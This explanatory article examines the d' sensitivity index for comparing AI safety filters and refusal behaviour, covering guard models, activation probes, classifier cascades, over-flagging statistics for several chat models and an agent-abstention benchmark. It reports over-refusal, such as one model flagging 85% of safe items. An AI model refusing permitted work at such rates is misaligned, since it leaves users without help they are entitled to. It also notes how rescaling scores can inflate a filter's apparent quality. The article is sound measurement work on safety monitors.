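# The sensitivity index d' as a measure for comparing AI safety filters, and the limits of its equal-variance assumption

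## Safety filters, thresholds and the definition of d'

The sensitivity index d' (read "d prime") measures how well a detector tells two kinds of case apart. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to describe yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, such as whether a blip on a radar screen is an aircraft or a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour. Researchers now apply the theory to AI systems, where one natural use is comparing safety filters. A safety filter is a classifier that scores each prompt to an AI system, or each response from it, for harm and flags the item when the score reaches a threshold. The index d' measures how far apart the average scores of safe and harmful content lie, in units of the scores' spread. It is useful for comparing filters because it should not depend on the threshold the operator chooses.

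Such comparisons are now relevant to release decisions. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop quoted the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). To justify ending such a pause, a company has to know that its new filter is better than the old one at telling harmful content from safe content, and not simply stricter.

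### From score to flag

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a small prompt filter. The filter converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classifiers trained on embeddings compute the probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter then compares this probability with a threshold to decide whether to block the prompt. With the same classifiers, it blocks more prompts at a threshold of 0.03 than at 0.50, including more harmless ones. At 0.50, it may miss some harmful prompts.

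When a filter flags an item, the operator may refuse the request, cut off the response partway or pass the item to a slower check. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it sent queries on some topics to its next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company tuned these safeguards conservatively, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In biology, Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch. It accepted that this would produce many false positives because it judged that misuse in that field could be catastrophic. A filter that blocks nearly every biology question will stop nearly every dangerous one, even if it cannot tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

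Filters also differ in where the score comes from. A fine-tuned guard model is a language model trained further solely to judge content. An early example is *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which was built at Meta from a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Its training examples came from a set of 13,997 prompts and responses that an in-house team had labelled. The first word of the model's answer is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it assigns to that word serves as the score. Newer guard models can score a response while the AI system is still writing it. The one in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) computes, at every token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the response so far is unsafe. It classifies the response as unsafe once one token's probability exceeds a high threshold or two consecutive tokens' probabilities exceed a lower one, and later tokens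 can't reverse that verdict. Anyone who wants a single score per response from such a filter must first decide how to reduce these probabilities to one number.

A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations of the language model it guards, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. It then adds a constant and applies a function that maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Since the language model computes the activations anyway, the probe requires very little extra computation.

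The remaining kind of filter is a general-purpose language model prompted to look for harm. Kramár and colleagues also tested this kind, using three Gemini models. They attached each user's text to a fixed detection prompt and parsed the reply. The reply gives a decision but no score, so the operator has no threshold to move.

Deployed systems often combine different kinds of filter. In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, a probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and a prompted language model classifies the rest. When about 8% of prompts went to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either part alone, though the error bars were wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at Anthropic that screens all traffic with a probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe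 with a fine-tuned guard model.

### Four outcomes, and the trouble with accuracy

Suppose that a tester knows the right answer for every item in a test set. A flag on a harmful item is then a hit, and a harmful item that passes is a miss. A flag on a safe item is a false alarm, and a safe item that passes is a correct rejection. Two rates carry all the information in these four counts, apart from the size and mix of the test:

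- the hit rate H, hits divided by all harmful items, which machine-learning papers call recall or the true-positive rate;
- the false-alarm rate F, false alarms divided by all safe items, also known as the false-positive rate.

A filter's operating point is its pair of H and F at the deployed threshold. The same scheme fits any yes-or-no response to harm, with or without a visible score. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to chat models that have no separate filter, and counts an explicit refusal as a flag.

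The most familiar summary of such a test is accuracy, the share of all items that the filter gets right. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and safe items, accuracy is 0.5 + (H − F)/2. Teaching notes from the University of Birmingham give this formula alongside the one for d'. The table below applies the accuracy formula to two invented filters, A and B, with A at three thresholds. The last column gives the accuracy of the same settings when only 1% of traffic is harmful.

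| Filter and threshold | H | F | Accuracy, half the items harmful | Accuracy, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| A, middle | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.95 |
| A, high | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.987 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Filter A gives each item the same score in all three of its rows. Only the threshold changes, and A's accuracy on the balanced test ranges from 0.86 to 0.925 as a result. A is a much better detector than B, but at A's high threshold, which suits a balanced test badly, the two have the same accuracy. A buyer who saw only that result would think they were equally good. When 1% of traffic is harmful, the high threshold gives A the best accuracy of its three settings, but this is still below the 0.99 of a filter that never flags anything.

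Accuracy therefore mixes the ability to tell harmful from safe with the tendency to flag. The entry *Signal Detection Theory* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the first discriminability and the second response bias. Mixing them can make a detector look better than it is. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model that grades building damage from images, notes that if many buildings in a benchmark deserve the grade "red", a model that starts answering "red" more readily can gain recall and accuracy while its ability to discriminate stays the same or gets worse.

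### The ROC curve and the area under it

One solution is to compare the filters at every threshold. As the threshold is lowered step by step from above all the scores, plotting H on the vertical axis against F on the horizontal axis traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The name comes from radar receivers. The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the filter flags nothing, to the upper right corner, where it flags everything. A filter that scores at random produces a straight diagonal between these corners. The better the filter, the further its curve bows towards the upper left, where H is high and F is low. The three rows for A in the table are points on one curve, and the row for B is a point on a lower curve.

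The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for the diagonal and 1 for perfect separation. Ignoring ties, it is the chance that a randomly drawn harmful item scores higher than a randomly drawn safe item. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each threshold. The height of a strip is the share of harmful items that score at that threshold. Its length, from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot, is 1 − F, the share of safe items that score below the threshold. The strip's area is therefore the chance of drawing a harmful item with that score and a safe item with a lower one. Adding up the strips for all thresholds gives the total chance that the harmful item scores higher.

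That argument doesn't depend on the shape of the score distributions. But computing the AUC requires a score for every item, or at least results at many thresholds, and a prompted language model provides only a single pair of H and F, as do many published evaluations. One pair is enough to compute d', but only with an assumption about the shape of the score distributions.

### The equal-variance model

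That assumption is as old as the theory. Radar researchers had to decide when a noisy trace showed a real echo, and in 1954 Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published a general mathematical treatment of the problem. Tanner and Swets applied the idea to human vision the same year. Psychologists who asked people whether they had seen a faint light had a problem much like the one in the table, because a cautious person with good eyesight may say "yes" no more often than a less cautious person with poor eyesight. In *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which is still a standard reference, Green and Swets criticised the older methods of their field for failing to separate sensitivity from bias.

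In the equal-variance model, the version that psychologists use most, the scores of safe items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The scores of harmful items follow another, with a higher mean and the same standard deviation. If the two standard deviations differ, the computed d' changes with the threshold.

A score that is a probability between 0 and 1 cannot be strictly normal, because a normal distribution has no end points. But the equal-variance model assumes only that there is some common scale on which both sets of scores are normal with equal spread. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the items leaves H and F unchanged, provided the threshold is rescaled too. For instance, the logistic-regression classifier in *Reflex-Guard* computes an unbounded raw score and then converts it to a probability. A threshold of 0.50 on the probability is 0 on the raw scale, and a threshold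 of 0.03 is about −3.5, so the filter flags the same prompts on either scale.

### Deriving d' and c

Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Its inverse, z, takes a share and returns the point below which that share lies. Half the curve lies below its mean, so z(0.50) = 0, while z(0.90) = 1.282 and z(0.05) = −1.645. The steps of the derivation are as follows.

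1. Subtract the mean of the safe scores from every score and divide by the common standard deviation. The safe curve now has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful curve also has a standard deviation of 1, and its centre lies at the distance between the two original means, in standard deviations. That distance is d'.
2. Let t be the threshold on this new scale. F is the area of the safe curve above t. Because the curve is symmetrical, that area equals Φ(−t), and so z(F) = −t.
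3. H is the area of the harmful curve above t. The centre of that curve lies d' − t above the threshold, which makes the area Φ(d' − t), and so z(H) = d' − t.
4. Subtract the one from the other: z(H) − z(F) = (d' − t) + t = d'. The threshold has cancelled out.
5. The willingness to flag is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves, which lies at d'/2. This is the criterion, c = t − d'/2. Putting in the results of steps 2 and 4 gives c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

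A filter with a positive c is biased against flagging, and one with a negative c is biased towards it. At c = 0 the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two formulas to study language models' decisions to act. Conventions for c vary. Landy measures the criterion from the centre of the noise curve (here the safe curve), so subtracting d'/2 from Landy's figure gives the c used here.

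At its middle threshold, filter A has H = 0.90 and F = 0.05. The threshold is 1.645 standard deviations above the safe mean and 1.282 below the harmful mean, so d', the distance between the means, is about 2.93. The criterion is −½(1.282 − 1.645), or about 0.18, so the threshold is slightly above the midpoint between the means and the filter is slightly reluctant to flag.

Raising the threshold until F falls to 0.01 puts it 2.326 standard deviations above the safe mean and 0.600 below the harmful mean, with 73% of the harmful curve above it. The two distances still add up to 2.93, but c rises to 0.86. Lowering the threshold until F reaches 0.20 changes the distances to 0.842 and 2.085, which gives an H of 0.98 and a c of −0.62. These are A's other two rows in the table. d' is the same in both because a standard deviation is the same length on both curves, so the threshold moves away from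 one mean by as much as it moves towards the other. For B, d' is 2.16 and c is 0. B therefore matches the strict version of A in accuracy, but it is much worse at telling harmful from safe inputs and flags more readily. The AUCs, about 0.98 for A and 0.94 for B under the model, also rank A above B.

In this example, d' stays constant because the hit rates were calculated from the model. Testing whether a real filter behaves the same way requires data.

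A filter that raises no false alarms in a test has F = 0, and z(0) is minus infinity, so d' is infinite. The usual correction adds half an item to each of the four counts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* does this throughout, following *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999). The corrected d' depends on the size of the test. With no false alarms, z(F) is −2.81 for 200 safe prompts and −3.48 for 2,000, so the larger test gives a d' that is 0.67 higher at the same hit rate.

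d' is a property of the filter, but whoever runs the filter chooses the threshold c. Landy derives the threshold with the best expected result from the ratio of safe to harmful items in the traffic and how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. The best c is the natural logarithm of the product of these two quantities, divided by d'. It is higher when harmful items are rarer and lower when misses are worse relative to false alarms. For example, if 1% of the traffic is harmful and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the product is 99/20. For filter A, the best c is then about 0.55, which gives an F of 0.02 and an H of 0.82.

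Developers seldom have agreed figures for those costs, and they set thresholds by other rules. Cunningham and colleagues chose thresholds at which their classifiers would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, giving more weight to false alarms.

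## Three ways to compute d', and the sense in which it is free of the threshold

An operator who knows only a filter's hit rate and false-alarm rate can compute d' in one way, as z(H) − z(F). An operator who has kept the score of every test item has two more options, and researchers call all three results d'. The three are equal under the equal-variance model. Outside it they can differ by a factor of two or more, even for a single filter, so they need separate names:

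- One-point d' is z(H) − z(F) at a single threshold.
- Decidability is the mean harmful score minus the mean safe score, divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. The name comes from iris recognition.
- Area d' is √2 × z(AUC).

Decidability is close to Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size in psychology. Cohen's d generally weights each group's variance by the number of items in the group, while decidability weights the two variances equally. If a test has far more safe items than harmful ones, the standard deviation used in Cohen's d depends almost entirely on the spread of the safe scores.

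### Why the three agree under the equal-variance model

Suppose both sets of scores are normal on the reported scale, with means m_S (safe) and m_H (harmful) and the same standard deviation σ. As derived earlier from the two rates, one-point d' then equals (m_H − m_S)/σ at every threshold. Decidability has the same value, because the average of the two variances is σ².

Area d' is computed from the AUC, which is the chance that a random harmful score is higher than a random safe score. The harmful score minus the safe score is normally distributed with mean m_H − m_S and, since the variances of independent quantities add, standard deviation σ√2. The AUC is therefore Φ((m_H − m_S)/(σ√2)), which is Φ(d'/√2). Taking z of both sides and multiplying by √2 gives d' = √2 × z(AUC). *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy* (Swets, 1986) gives the same relation for an ROC curve that becomes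 a straight line of slope 1 when replotted in z units.

If the scores are normal but have different standard deviations, decidability and area d' still agree. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances, which is twice their average, so the same algebra applies. Their common value is d_a, the version of d' for unequal variances. One-point d' now changes with the threshold, so it no longer matches d_a. On one such curve that Swets plotted, one-point d' falls from about 2.7 at the strict end to about 1.3 at the lenient end.

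With other shapes, all three can differ. For example, if safe scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and harmful scores between 0.5 and 1.5, both standard deviations are 0.289 and decidability is 1.73. The AUC is 0.875, which makes area d' 1.63. One-point d' is 1.35 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.53 at 0.90, and it grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, because F falls to zero while half of the harmful items still score above the threshold.

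### One filter on three scales

Decidability has a further weakness even when the equal-variance model holds exactly. Suppose a filter's logits are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 for both safe and harmful items, with a mean of −3 for safe items and 0 for harmful ones. (A logit is the logarithm of the odds, an unbounded raw score that can be converted to a probability.) The AUC is then 0.983, and all three versions of d' are 3.00.

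Now suppose the developer instead reports probabilities, by passing each logit x through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Finding the new means and standard deviations requires numerically integrating the sigmoid and its square against each normal curve. The table gives the results, along with those for a developer who reports odds, e^x.

| Reported scale | Safe mean | Safe standard deviation | Harmful mean | Harmful standard deviation | Decidability |
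|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Probability | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 2.78 |
| Odds | 0.082 | 0.108 | 1.649 | 2.161 | 1.02 |

The sigmoid is nearly flat around −3 and steepest at 0. Logits of −4 and −2, one standard deviation either side of the safe mean, become probabilities of 0.02 and 0.12. Logits of −1 and 1, one standard deviation either side of the harmful mean, become 0.27 and 0.73. The harmful probabilities therefore have about three times the standard deviation of the safe ones.

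Both rescalings keep the items in the same order, so one-point d' and area d' stay at 3.00. For example, a threshold of −1.5 on the logit scale becomes 0.182 on the probability scale and 0.223 on the odds scale, and all three give H = 0.933 and F = 0.067.

The equal-variance model fits this filter perfectly, but someone who saw only the histograms of probabilities might conclude that it had failed. "Unequal variance" means that no single rescaling makes both sets of scores normal with the same spread. This is a claim about the ROC curve, so a histogram on an arbitrary scale can't settle it. Swets similarly notes in a footnote that fitting a straight line to the ROC curve in z units assumes a form for the curve, which testers can observe, but does not require the scores themselves to be normal. The opposite mistake is also possible, since the evenly spread scores above have equal standard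 deviations but don't fit the model.

This affects comparisons between filters because guard models and probes commonly output probabilities. If the example filter's developer reported odds, a weaker filter with a decidability of 2 on the logit scale would appear to beat it. A developer could also raise decidability on purpose by adding 1.5 to every logit and multiplying the result by a large number before applying the sigmoid. This pushes almost every score close to 0 or 1 and raises decidability towards 3.47 without changing the order of the items. Cohen's d is even more erratic. With 10,000 safe items and 100 harmful ones, it would be about 6.0 on the probability scale.

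### What "threshold-free" means for each version

Under the equal-variance model, z(H) − z(F) is provably the same at every threshold, so d' computed from one operating point is threshold-free if the model fits the filter. Whether it fits is an empirical question that a single operating point cannot settle, because some equal-variance model fits any pair of rates strictly between 0 and 1 perfectly.

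Stanislaw and Todorov make this point about yes-or-no experiments on people, and regard the assumption of equal standard deviations as particularly suspect. They recommend asking for graded ratings, which supply several points on the ROC curve. A filter's scores can also supply these points. Kornbrot's *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice* (2005) reports mixed results from human experiments. In a very large number of perception and memory experiments, d' and similar measures stayed constant when researchers changed people's willingness to say "yes" between conditions. When researchers instead computed the measures from confidence ratings, the results generally depended somewhat on the rating. Moving a threshold through a filter's stored scores is more like the rating experiments, so d' may not stay constant.

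Decidability is calculated without a threshold. The University of Cambridge's *Decision Environment for Iris Recognition* presents this as an advantage for comparing biometric systems, and adds that the index applies to any measure of similarity. Both statements are true of the calculation. But the page also describes d' as a measure of how much reducing one error rate must raise the other. That trade-off is the ROC curve, which is identical in every row of the table above, while decidability varies from 1.02 to 3.00.

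Area d' depends on neither the threshold nor the scale, but it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would deploy. The AUC averages the hit rate equally over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. In half of that range, the filter flags more than half of safe traffic. Only a thousandth of the range lies at or below 0.1%, the refusal rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers.

The useful region has little effect on area d'. Suppose the top-scoring 1% of safe items in the example outscored every harmful item. The filter would then catch nothing at any false-alarm rate below 1%, but its AUC would fall only from 0.983 to 0.977, and its area d' from 3.0 to 2.8.

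A d' computed without a threshold may therefore reveal very little about how a filter performs at the threshold an operator cares about. Under the equal-variance model, d' determines the whole ROC curve, because H = Φ(d' + z(F)). For instance, if d' is 3 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, the hit rate must be 46%. Without the model, one-point d' determines the hit rate only at the threshold where the tester measured it, and the other two versions don't determine it at any chosen false-alarm rate.

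### What biometrics learned from the index

Since at least the 1990s, researchers have used d' to compare biometric systems, which decide whether two samples, such as two iris images, come from the same person. Williams (1996), in *The use of d´ as a “decidability” index*, called d' a "criterion-independent" measure of how easily people can be told apart with a given template and method of capture. The second Noisy Iris Challenge Evaluation, which tested matching on visible-light images, ranked entries by decidability (d'). It attracted 67 research groups, according to Bowyer (2012), in *The Results of the NICE.II Iris Biometrics Competition*. Such a ranking is open to the rescaling problem, because unless the rules fix the scale of the scores, an entrant can raise its d' by transforming them, without matching irises any more accurately.

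Iris recognition also shows that d' can leave out much of a system's value. The score is the share of bits that differ between two digital codes. According to the University of Cambridge page, about 10% of bits typically differ between images of the same eye. For different eyes, the share clusters very tightly around 45%, and the chance that it falls to 25% or lower is about one in 10^14. That probability depends on the shape of the distribution's extreme tail, which the mean and variance do not describe.

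For testing in general, *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) advises testers to put the actual scores in order and compute both error rates at each possible threshold. They should "under no circumstances" replace either histogram with a model of the underlying distribution. Reducing the scores to a d' and then predicting error rates from it breaks this rule. Observed scores provide little information about error rates too low for the test to measure, but following the rule ensures that readers can see where the data end.

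The equal error rate, a popular summary in biometrics, has a similar problem. It is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. One-point d' at that threshold is −2 × z(equal error rate), so two systems with the same equal error rate have the same one-point d' there. They may still perform very differently at other thresholds. SPIE's *Rethinking the effective assessment of biometric systems* shows two ROC curves that cross at the same equal error rate. One system is better for high-security uses and the other for consumer electronics. Sugrim (2019), in conference slides on authentication, shows systems with about the same equal error rate but very different hit rates at a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and attributes the difference to how the scores overlap.

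National identity schemes had to choose which region of the ROC curve to use, because finding people who have enrolled twice means comparing everyone with everyone else, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the population. Daugman (2007), in *New Methods in Iris Recognition*, analysed 200 billion comparisons among 632,500 irises from the United Arab Emirates. He examined rules for normalising scores according to how much of the iris is visible, in relation to different regions of the ROC curve and different database sizes. Unlike the sigmoid, which treats equal scores alike, such a normalisation can change which of two comparisons scores higher, and so it can change the ROC curve. Similarly, a developer who divided each prompt's harm score by the prompt's length would have a new filter and would need to test it again.

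### Why A' is not assumption-free

Doubts about the equal-variance model have led some researchers to prefer an index called A', which Pollack and Norman introduced in 1964 as a "nonparametric" measure. Like one-point d', it requires only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. When H is at least as large as F, the formula is

A' = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)].

A' estimates the area under the ROC curve. One point does not determine a curve, so any such estimate has to assume the shape of the rest. A' can look safer than d' only because its formula contains no explicit distribution. Swets argued that no approach to such data is model-free, and proposed revealing an index's implicit model by plotting every pair of F and H that gives the same value of the index. The resulting curve is the ROC that the index implies. For d', it is the smooth curve of the equal-variance model. For balanced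 accuracy, it is a straight line parallel to the diagonal. For A', it is close to an arc of an ellipse and meets the left-hand edge of the plot above the lower-left corner.

At F = 0, the formula for A' reduces to 0.75 + H/4, so a filter that flags one harmful item in a hundred and no safe ones gets an A' of about 0.75, halfway between chance and perfection. If A' stays at 0.9 as the threshold changes, the filter can catch 60% of harmful items with no false alarms, as if those items had scores that no safe item could reach. That is a strong assumption, and Swets found that measured ROC curves from many fields do not have this shape.

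The error can reverse a comparison. Filter A in the earlier accuracy table has a d' of 2.93 at each of its three thresholds, but its A' is 0.94 at a false-alarm rate of 0.20, 0.96 at 0.05 and 0.93 at 0.01. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001, its A' drops to 0.86. Filter B has an A' of 0.92 at its own threshold. A buyer comparing these last two values would choose B, although under the model B would catch only 18% of harmful items at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, and A would catch 43%.

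The same objection applies to Yule's Q, an older statistic that one psychologist recommended over d' in 1984, partly because it seemed to make weaker assumptions. Swets showed that Q implies the ROC curve of two equal-variance logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal. Q and d' lead to nearly the same conclusions in the middle of the plot, but they diverge when F is small. If d' is held at 1, Q varies by about 17% as F goes from 0.01 to 0.10.

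Kornbrot suggests replacing the labels "parametric" and "nonparametric" with "model based" and "distribution free". The AUC is distribution free when a tester computes it from a full set of scores, because the data supply the whole curve. In Kornbrot's analysis of four people judging the lengths of lines, measures based on area were the most consistent. A' lacks that advantage because most of its curve has to be assumed.

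Swets advised collecting at least four points where possible. When only one is available, the remaining option is d' or a similar index such as Q, and its use is best justified when the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are nearly equal. In strict safety filters, these rates usually differ widely. For the two to be equal in a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would have to miss only 0.1% of harmful items, which corresponds to a d' of about 6.2.

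## Separating detection ability from willingness to flag in published comparisons

One-point d' is often the only version a reader can compute from a published evaluation. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports the rates needed for this, for general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models that judged the same items.

Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, split roughly evenly between harmful and safe. The items include jailbreak-style prompts (from the WildGuard benchmark), harmless prompts that sound dangerous (XSTest), pairs of prompts and responses (BeaverTails) and statements about social groups (ToxiGen). Hu gave each general-purpose model the same instruction and a choice between option A, which flags the content, and option B, which does not. Six open-weight models were tested this way, along with three reference models excluded from the main ranking. Four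 dedicated guard models judged the items in their own output formats.

### Similar ability, opposite habits

The d' and c values below are calculated from Hu's published rates, which are averages over the seven benchmarks. Hu does not report d'.

| Model | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.751 | 0.057 | 0.847 | 2.26 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.913 | 0.186 | 0.864 | 2.25 | −0.23 |
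| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.806 | 0.097 | 0.856 | 2.16 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.925 | 0.272 | 0.827 | 2.05 | −0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.792 | 0.165 | 0.815 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.739 | 0.151 | 0.795 | 1.67 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.898 | 0.403 | 0.745 | 1.52 | −0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.459 | 0.098 | 0.678 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.923 | 0.848 | 0.536 | 0.40 | −1.23 |

Ranking the models by d' instead of accuracy gives almost the same order. Only the top three places change, with gpt-4.1-mini moving from third to first. With about 700 items of each kind, the standard error of each d' near the top is roughly 0.09, so these three models are effectively tied. On a balanced test, accuracy ranks filters much as d' does unless their criteria differ a lot.

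The conversion explains the errors. Qwen2.5-32B raises more than three times as many false alarms as gpt-4.1-mini, which misses nearly three times as many harmful items, but their d' values differ by only 0.01. Under the equal-variance model, gpt-4.1-mini would catch 91% of harmful items, the same as Qwen, if its threshold were lowered until its false-alarm rate matched Qwen's 18.6%. An operator choosing between them on these figures would be choosing a threshold, although the two would no longer be tied if the zROC slope were not 1.

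Hu calls Llama-3.1-8B a systematic over-flagger, and it does flag 85% of safe items, but a stricter threshold would remove few of its errors. Under the equal-variance model, the highest accuracy possible at any threshold on a balanced test is Φ(d'/2), which is 58% for Llama, compared with the 54% it achieved. OLMo-2-7B, which flags too few items, could likewise improve only from 68% to 72% by flagging more.

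The same conversion qualifies Hu's finding that dedicated guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models. Hu left the Ethics benchmark out of this comparison because the guards were not built to make moral judgements. On the other six benchmarks, the d' of averaged rates is 2.35 for WildGuard 7B, 2.06 for Llama Guard 3, 1.86 for Aegis 7B and 1.77 for ShieldGemma 9B, compared with 2.20 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B. ShieldGemma has the lowest false-alarm rate of the four guards (3.8%) but also the lowest d', so its few false alarms are largely the result of a strict criterion (c = 0.89). WildGuard's lead may partly reflect the overlap between its training data and the benchmark of the same name.

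A low d' can also come from a disagreement about what counts as harm. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the filter misses most of the harmful BeaverTails items. Changing the threshold won't make a filter good at detecting something its developers did not train it to flag, but calling this weak detection would be misleading. Disputed labels can also lower d'. When two language models relabelled samples from six of the benchmarks, they agreed well with Hu's labels overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.87 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but agreement on the 25 Aegis items was only 0.61 and 0.68. A filter that judged those items as the two models did would get a lower d'.

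### How far the result belongs to the model

Hu reran four of the models on three benchmarks with the same content but the two answer letters exchanged, so that A meant "do not flag". On the Ethics items, the swap moved OLMo's c from 1.36 to −1.33, and the model went from flagging almost nothing to flagging almost all the harmful items and most of the safe ones. Its d' rose from 1.04 to 1.44. On the WildGuard items, Gemma's c went from −0.25 to 0.51 and its d' from 1.85 to 2.08. With about 100 items of each kind, a change of 0.2 in d' is within sampling error, so the swap appears to have changed almost only Gemma's threshold.

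The difference is much larger for Llama, whose d' on the WildGuard items is 0.34 with the original letters and 1.53 with the letters exchanged. Its last place in the table is therefore due in large part to the answer format. A strong tendency to answer A probably masked whatever the model had detected, though the rates alone can't confirm this. The d' of a prompted model describes the model together with its prompt, so a comparison between two such models holds only for the prompt that the tester used.

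### Averaging over benchmarks

The d' of averaged rates is not the average d'. OLMo shows the difference most clearly, because it is the only one of the six open-weight models with no rate of exactly 0 or 1 on any benchmark (such rates need a correction first). These are its results on each benchmark, from the rates in Hu's appendix:

| Benchmark | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.84 | 0.09 | 2.34 |
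| WildGuard | 0.69 | 0.06 | 2.05 |
| ToxiGen | 0.28 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| ToxiChat | 0.34 | 0.02 | 1.64 |
| Ethics | 0.21 | 0.03 | 1.07 |
| Aegis | 0.79 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| BeaverTails | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.08 |

The average of the seven d' values is 1.40, but d' computed from the averaged rates is only 1.19. It is lower because an ROC curve is bowed, so the average of two different points on the curve lies below it. Filter A from the earlier accuracy table has a d' of 2.93 at both its low and its high threshold, but averaging the rates from those two settings gives H = 0.855 and F = 0.105, and a d' of only 2.31. Averaging the rates therefore gives too low a d' for a model whose willingness to flag varies between benchmarks, as OLMo's does, even where its ability is constant.

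OLMo separates harmful from safe prompts fairly well on XSTest but does no better than chance on BeaverTails, so neither average describes it well. An operator screening prompts would need different rows of this table from one screening responses.

### Why the weak detector came out cheapest

Hu also asked which model would cost least to use. If π is the base rate and a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, the cost per item is

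R = (1 − π)F + πλ(1 − H).

Hu evaluated this formula for base rates from 1% to 50% and for λ of 1, 5 and 10. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest expected loss for most of these combinations. But OLMo, which has the second-lowest d', has the lowest loss at a base rate of 1% for all three values of λ, and at 5% and 10% when λ is 1, meaning that a miss counts as much as a false alarm.

OLMo does better when harm is rare because nearly all the loss then comes from false alarms, and it raises about half as many as Qwen. At a base rate of 1% with λ = 10, the loss per item is 0.151 for OLMo and 0.193 for Qwen. This correctly identifies which of these models to use if nobody can change how readily it flags, but it is weak evidence about detection. A filter that never flags anything has a loss of πλ, or 0.100 here, and it beats OLMo in every cell of the grid that OLMo wins. The grid also omits the two OpenAI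 models, which make fewer errors of both kinds than OLMo and so would have a lower loss at any base rate.

If each filter could use its best threshold, the order would reverse. At π = 1% and λ = 10, the earlier formula for the best criterion under the equal-variance model gives c = 1.02 for Qwen and 1.93 for OLMo. Qwen would flag 1.6% of safe items and 54% of harmful ones, at a cost of 0.062. OLMo would flag 0.6% and 9%, at a cost of 0.097, barely less than having no filter. Qwen would have the lower cost at any base rate and cost ratio, because under this model the filter with the higher d' has the higher ROC curve at every false-alarm rate.

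Both calculations have a weakness. The first treats each model's threshold as fixed, although an operator could set a threshold on the probability of "flag", which Hu recorded for each open-weight model. Hu's remark that the choice of model sets the balance of false alarms and misses is true only if each model always gives the more probable answer. The second calculation moves Qwen's false-alarm rate from the measured 18.6% to 1.6%, and relies on an assumed curve to extrapolate that far. Hu released the score for each item, so anyone can replace the extrapolation with a measured curve.

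### Refusal and abstention as detection responses

A chat model's refusal can count as a flag, so the flag need not come from a separate filter. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat an AI agent's decision to stop the same way. They built 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should carry out one and should decline the other or ask a question, for instance because the instructions contradict each other.

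Across 17 models, d' ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95% intervals that do not overlap, so the models differ in how well they separate the tasks and not only in their eagerness to act. Comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash supports this conclusion without any assumption about distributions. Both stopped on about 5.5% of the tasks they should have completed, but their published d' and c imply that Pro stopped on 68% of the tasks it should have declined and Flash on 46%. At equal false-alarm rates, the model with more hits is the better detector at that operating point. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, by contrast, have nearly the same d' (1.73 and 1.78) but very different criteria (0.01 and 0.47).

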